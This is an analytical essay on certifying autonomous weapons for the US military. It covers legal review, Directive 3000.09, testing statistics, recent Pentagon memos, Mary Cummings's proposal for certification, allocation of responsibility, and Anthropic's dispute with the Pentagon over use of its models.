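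| Legal review | Would international law prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances? | Military and Pentagon lawyers |
| Senior review | May the military develop or field this weapon? | Three senior officials |
| Order to use it | Is this attack lawful and worth the risk, here and now? | The commander |

The legal review is based on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war. The article requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires a legal review.

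Article 36 does not set a maximum error rate. A missile may be lawful even if it fails to launch half the time, and a shell that spreads poison gas is unlawful no matter how reliable it is. The lawyer still needs the testers' figures, because a weapon that soldiers can't direct at a military target is unlawful however they use it. In programme C, the invented aircraft attacked a bus on one of its ten flights. A lawyer would want to know how the bus appeared in the aircraft's sensor data, and whether the intended use would take the aircraft near buses.

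Approval at one stage doesn't settle the next. Suppose the lawyers and senior officials have approved programme C for open desert, but an hour before take-off the commander learns that a field hospital has moved in beside the radar. The commander has to reconsider the attack despite those approvals. A commander who badly needs the aircraft also can't waive the legal review. A capability rating would supply evidence for the other three decisions without making any of them.

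### What Directive 3000.09 asks of testers

Directive 3000.09 requires the senior review. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the original version in 2012. His *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) annotates the revised text and identifies its main changes.

An autonomous weapon normally goes through the review twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that it accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target, and that test plans exist. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The three officials look at test results, including how the weapon performed in realistic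 conditions against possible enemy action. They check that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, and that somebody will monitor it for changes that could cause failures.

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. A weapon is exempt if an operator supervises it while it defends a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles, as the Phalanx does, and it targets equipment and not people. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, unless they have an autonomous mode. The invented aircraft would therefore need the review because of programme C, even if its commanders planned to use only A and B. Its developers couldn't avoid the review by arguing that an operator had already selected "radars" as the target, because the directive allows an operator to select a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, and a type of target doesn't count as a group.

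The testing rules apply to exempt weapons too. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, including analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data.

The 2012 version required these measures to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated. The 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so, which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The change is only partial, because the new directive's section on testing still uses "ensure". The newer phrase is more accurate, since no number of flights can ensure that programme C will work.

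The directive doesn't put a number on "sufficient", so two officials can read it very differently. If one would accept 90% reliability and the other wants 99%, both at 90% confidence, the first needs 22 flights without a failure and the second needs 230, and both could say they had followed the directive. The text says the standard should reflect the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that might hit a bus needs better evidence than one that can hit only empty sea. Its glossary adds that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. That level can be above zero, but officials have to decide for themselves what it is.

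In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 text named three officials, joined by "and", who could request a waiver together. The new text uses "or", so on Scharre's reading any one of them can now request it. The waiver covers the review and its guidelines but not the separate section on testing, so a weapon could go without the three signatures and still need test flights.

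Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the review is in practice. Breaking Defense inferred from an earlier Pentagon statement that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or any that did had received a waiver. After the 2023 revision, the department would not say much about reviews of particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

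### The pressure to revise the directive

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to review the directive every year, in addition to the update due in September. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the policy's first fixed revision cycle. The memorandum also gave the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. White House officials review these methods before any publication, so the public may never see them. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions". That resembles a capability rating with an envelope, but without a probability or a confidence level.

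Military Times reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He cited better technology, what adversaries might do, and lessons from the war with Iran. Senators at the hearing also discussed a request to raise the budget of the Pentagon's main group for autonomous weapons from $225 million to $55 billion.

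A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths if the new directive compressed testing (Gallego, 2026). He also raised the possibility that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally expels American forces. Test plans seldom cover this. To cover it in programme C, the team of soldiers with plywood should try to make the aircraft attack something politically disastrous, as well as trying to hide the radar.

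Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first, and that Congress could do more good by legislating for human judgement. He has a point, since soldiers don't want weapons that fail or hit their own side. But that incentive is stronger for errors a unit will quickly notice, such as an aircraft missing radars, than for errors it may never learn about, such as the aircraft hitting a farmer's lorry.

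Congress has considered writing parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require the senior review by law, specify criteria for testing, and create a register of failures and near misses, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The register would help certifiers a good deal, because near misses are more common than disasters and show up sooner. The House committee's draft gives the Pentagon more discretion over testing. But it would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Software that lists targets can cause a wrong attack even if it isn't a weapon itself.

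### Faster approvals and a new targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg News obtained the document, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a person initiates them. It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The document also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war.

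Doctrine of this kind would change what testers have to measure, though it isn't approval for any weapon. If the aircraft starts an attack and a person may only stop it, that person becomes part of the safety case. Suppose the aircraft chooses a wrong target on 2% of missions and the operator catches half of those errors in time, so that wrong attacks happen on 1% of missions. If the operator is watching ten aircraft and catches only one error in ten, the figure rises to 1.8%. Testers would have to fly programme C with a tired operator and a realistic workload to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

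Hegseth has also pushed for faster approval of counter-drone weapons, some of which have to act very quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo he signed on 28 September, which sets a target of ten days for a legal review once the lawyers have the information they need. Under the memo, commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon. One service can't repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change has created a new risk. Approvers will issue temporary or conditional approvals where testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo in November, so some details may have changed.

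Much of this would suit a scheme of capability ratings. A certificate that states its envelope lets the Navy reuse the Army's evidence, and a temporary approval is a narrow licence with an expiry date. Counting delay as a risk is also fair, since soldiers without a defence against drones may die while they wait. The ten days are reasonable if the testers have already finished. If they haven't, the lawyer can only approve on too little evidence or refuse, and the memo requires a signed explanation for a refusal.

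### Letting competitions and combat decide

Project Agincourt, which Hegseth launched on 30 September, is meant to lead to a four-star command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut", according to MeriTalk. They also promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

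The emphasis on performance is welcome, and a certifier would want the data from all three. But a competition only ranks weapons, and a commander needs to know how well the winner works. The winner's score also tends to overstate its reliability. Suppose five companies enter aircraft that all have a true reliability of 70%, and each flies ten independent trials. Any particular aircraft has about a 15% chance of passing nine or more, but the chance that at least one of the five does is about 55%. The Pentagon would probably see a winner that scored 90% or better, even though all five aircraft are equally good.

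Testers can remedy this cheaply by using the competition only to choose a weapon, then flying the winner in new trials and rating it only on those. Exercises need similar care, because their planners may leave out whatever would stop the exercise, such as heavy jamming. Combat is the most realistic test, but its records have the gaps described earlier, and a weapon that mistakes buses for targets could kill civilians before anyone discovers the fault.

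The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. Vincent (2026) obtained a later memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets dates for nominating a commander and for talks with Congress about the command's powers. The memo adds that the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support in Congress was doubtful.

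### Who does the testing

Testers often have to interpret what they see, so whom they work for can affect the results they report. Suppose programme C flies 100 trials, with 85 clear successes, 5 clear failures and 10 abandoned attacks that could count either way. A tester who wants the aircraft in service could report a 95% success rate, and a sceptical one 85%, without either falsifying anything.

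The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation has some protection from this pressure. By law, the director reports directly to the defense secretary and sends an annual report to Congress, so the people who run a weapons programme can't suppress a bad result. Under the 2023 directive, the director also oversees standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons and judges whether weapons under the office's oversight have met them.

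In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 46 people, roughly half the previous number, saying some of its work was redundant. Liang reports that the 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee's bill, meanwhile, would put the office in charge of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against enemies who adapt. A smaller office can still set standards and read other people's reports, but it can send fewer of its own experts to watch the flights, and they are the people most likely to question the scoring of the ten abandoned attacks.

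Testing may also move closer to the users. The same bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with authority to run its own operational tests, according to Greenberg Traurig. The law firm expects a task force under Project Agincourt to handle operational testing, training and deployment together. People who have to use a weapon will notice faults that a specialist tester might miss, and the armed services have long had their own test agencies. But a command that exists to field autonomous weapons quickly will find it hard to report that one isn't ready. If it does run the tests, an outside office could at least write the scoring rules beforehand and rescore a random sample of flights.

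A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, suggests that staffing is a wider problem. The office questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, a certificate that depends on monitoring gives little assurance if the project's own official doesn't know whether the monitoring will happen.

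### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so the treaty requires it to carry out legal reviews. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's main set of rules on AI, dates from November 2024 and covers systems throughout their life. It makes senior officers responsible for ensuring that each part of the ministry complies.

British safety practice traditionally requires engineers to show that equipment is safe to operate, and users to show that they operate it safely. The US Navy makes much the same division between clearing an aircraft and qualifying its pilot. An autonomous system complicates both divisions because it is both the equipment and the operator. One British proposal merges the two questions and asks whether the system is "safe to operate itself safely". The phrase is clumsy, but it rightly makes engineers responsible for answering both questions.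 For programme B, they would have to show that the aircraft is structurally sound and that it recognises and responds to a rising wind. Someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Its reliability principle, like the Pentagon's, calls for well-defined uses and testing within them. In 2022 NATO set up a review board to work on a certification standard. A shared standard could save a lot of money by letting one ally rely on another's test flights, but each member still carries out its own legal review and decides what to field.

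The United Nations talks concern which autonomous weapons states may have at all. Government experts meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and had until that treaty's 2026 review conference to finish work on a possible agreement. The states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a text. Their drafts have combined prohibitions on weapons that nobody could use lawfully with rules for the rest. Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban, and has called such weapons "morally repugnant". Certification can't address his objection, which would apply even to an autonomous weapon that never hit the wrong target.

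### The case for "meaningful human certification"

Many supporters of a treaty want every weapon to remain under "meaningful human control". Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that militaries should have to certify autonomous weapons to a strict standard instead of preserving a form of control that often means little.

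1. Nobody agrees on what meaningful control is. It might mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches until impact and can call it off.
2. People judge badly under pressure. In 1994, American fighters patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the attack. People were in control throughout.
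3. The control that matters most comes earlier, when people choose the target and the conditions for attacking it. They may have days for this, and lawyers to advise them.
4. Machines already do better than pilots against some targets. A Tomahawk cruise missile hits a fixed, well-mapped building more accurately than a pilot who is tired and under fire.
5. A future weapon might also beat people at recognising moving targets. If tests showed that it did, commanders would have an obligation to use it.

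She concludes that certification should have two layers. Senior people would certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Engineers and the military would certify that the weapon can identify and engage that target better than people could in similar circumstances. She also wants to end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

Cummings's first two premises are strong, but the third is weaker than it looks, as one of her own examples shows. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, because planners had chosen the wrong coordinates and a review failed to catch the error. Time pressure on a pilot was not the cause. A perfectly certified missile would also have hit the embassy, because it would have been given the same coordinates. Cummings accepts that people make mistakes at this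 layer, but replies that at least it is clear who made them.

The fourth premise doesn't extend to programme C. In 2019 Cummings herself thought computer vision was far too unreliable for targets that move or appear unexpectedly, and that people should keep that job for the time being. Vision systems have changed since then, so her judgement isn't evidence about a current one. Her test still applies, but it is harder to pass than it sounds. Suppose trained crews identify radars correctly 95% of the time, and the aircraft manages 97%. If the aircraft had to complete 59 trials without an error, enough to show more than 95% reliability with 95% confidence, it would fail about five times in six, despite being better than the crews. Giving it an 80% chance of passing would take roughly 600 trials, with some errors allowed. The testers would also need to measure the crews in the same conditions,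 since a crew's score in an office is a poor guide to how it would perform over a battlefield.

### Judging a particular attack

One reply to Cummings is that a certifier can't judge an attack that hasn't happened yet. International law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and both change with circumstances. Destroying a radar may matter a great deal an hour before an air raid but hardly at all the next day, and the street beside it fills up when a market opens. A certifier can't learn either fact from the weapon's record of recognising radars, even if that record is flawless.

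Cummings can answer that her first layer does this, because people approve the target. That works for the Tomahawk, whose planners know which building it will hit. In programme C, the commander approves a kind of target in a marked area, and the aircraft finds the particular radar later. The commander can be surer which radar that will be by marking a small area, checking it shortly beforehand and giving the aircraft twenty minutes instead of a day. These forms of human control depend on knowing what the aircraft can do, so certification and control look less like alternatives than Cummings suggests. The Pentagon's directive already calls for both.

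### When the certificate is wrong

Another reply is that a certificate may spread responsibility until nobody holds it. Suppose the authority certifies programme C, a commander orders its use, and the aircraft destroys a bus. Each party may have a reasonable excuse. The commander relied on the certificate, the authority relied on the testers, the testers used the scenarios they received, and the manufacturer built what the contract specified.

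A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". This at least makes somebody responsible and gives commanders a reason to ask hard questions. But it would be unfair to a commander who was given a certificate that left out an earlier attack on a bus. It would also do little to prevent further omissions, because the person who left out the attack would face no consequences.

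A better arrangement would attach responsibility to the particular error:

- Testers answer for missing or false results.
- The certifier answers for a claim that the results didn't support.
- The manufacturer answers for faults that it knew about and concealed.
- The commander answers for using the weapon outside its envelope, or for ignoring a hospital beside the radar.

This only works if each person signs a specific statement and the military keeps the logs. It also leaves the harder case in which nobody makes an error. Suppose programme C attacks the wrong object on exactly one mission in 1,000, the certificate gives that figure, and commanders order 500 missions within the envelope. The chance of at least one wrong attack is about 39%. Whoever licensed the programme knew about that risk and accepted it. That may have been the right decision if the alternative was bombing by tired pilots,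 but they made it, so they should explain it to the victims' families and arrange compensation.

Ending manufacturers' protection from liability, as Cummings proposes, would give them a strong reason to test. It might also discourage them from looking for faults, since a fault they never found is easier to defend in court than one they recorded. Punishing concealment more heavily than error would reduce this problem.

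### A duty to test before the war

The decisions so far concern a weapon that somebody wants to use, but there is also an argument that a state owes people the testing long before then. Just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how it is permissible to fight, has mostly considered the decision to go to war and conduct during it. Some philosophers add a third subject, the ethics of preparing for war, sometimes called *jus ante bellum*.

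The argument for a duty to test starts from a commander's obligation to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, including in the choice of weapons. To do this, the commander has to know how often each weapon hits the wrong thing. In wartime there may be no chance to find out, because the test ranges are busy and the enemy is advancing. A state that could have run the tests in peacetime but chose not to has made the precaution infeasible by its own decision, so it can't use the infeasibility as an excuse. A state that expects to use autonomous weapons therefore has a duty to test them while it still has time.

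States can't foresee every weapon they will need, and the duty has to allow for this. Ukraine could not have tested in 2021 a drone that its engineers designed in 2025, and a government that refused to use it might have lost more of its own civilians. But the duty can reasonably require a state to prepare the slow parts of testing in advance, such as test ranges, trained testers, scoring rules and photographs of buses from every angle. Testers could then learn much more about a new weapon in two days than if they started from nothing. On this view, cutting a test office in peacetime can be a moral failure even if no weapon is waiting for its report, because the cut endangers people in some later war.

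### What an AI developer and the Pentagon have said

AI companies can also refuse to supply a model. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI. Anthropic, which supplies its Claude language models to the Pentagon's classified networks, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

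According to the report NDTV carried, Anthropic insisted that its technology isn't yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that people should make the final decision to use force. The first claim is about performance, so good enough test results could overturn it, but the second could hold whatever the results. The first claim also concerns the large general-purpose models that such companies sell. It doesn't apply to the Phalanx, and it may not apply to a small network that only recognises radars.

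A developer knows its model's failures better than most outsiders do, so its warning deserves attention. But the developer also has a reputation to protect, and it may know little about how a weapon would use the model. A warning without figures for a particular task is also hard to check. "Not reliable enough" could mean that the model fails one time in five or one time in 10,000, and the failures could be in planning a search or in picking a target.

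The Pentagon's answer was mostly about control. An official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If so, the reliability of a fully autonomous weapon isn't yet a practical question for these models. But the official's statement is in tension with the expectation in the targeting doctrine that the military may need completely autonomous systems. The official who spoke to NOTUS went further, saying that Directive 3000.09 keeps a human operator in the loop. But the 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets out how to approve weapons that attack with no further input from an operator.

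At the Senate hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin objected to letting a private company decide the rules, and thought Congress should set limits. There is a good case for that, since voters can remove a senator but not a chief executive. A company's refusal also protects nobody for long if a less cautious rival will sell the Pentagon a similar model. Congress could require the Pentagon to test the claim about reliability directly, by trying a named model on one programme under stated operating conditions and giving the results to someone with no stake in selling or fielding the model.
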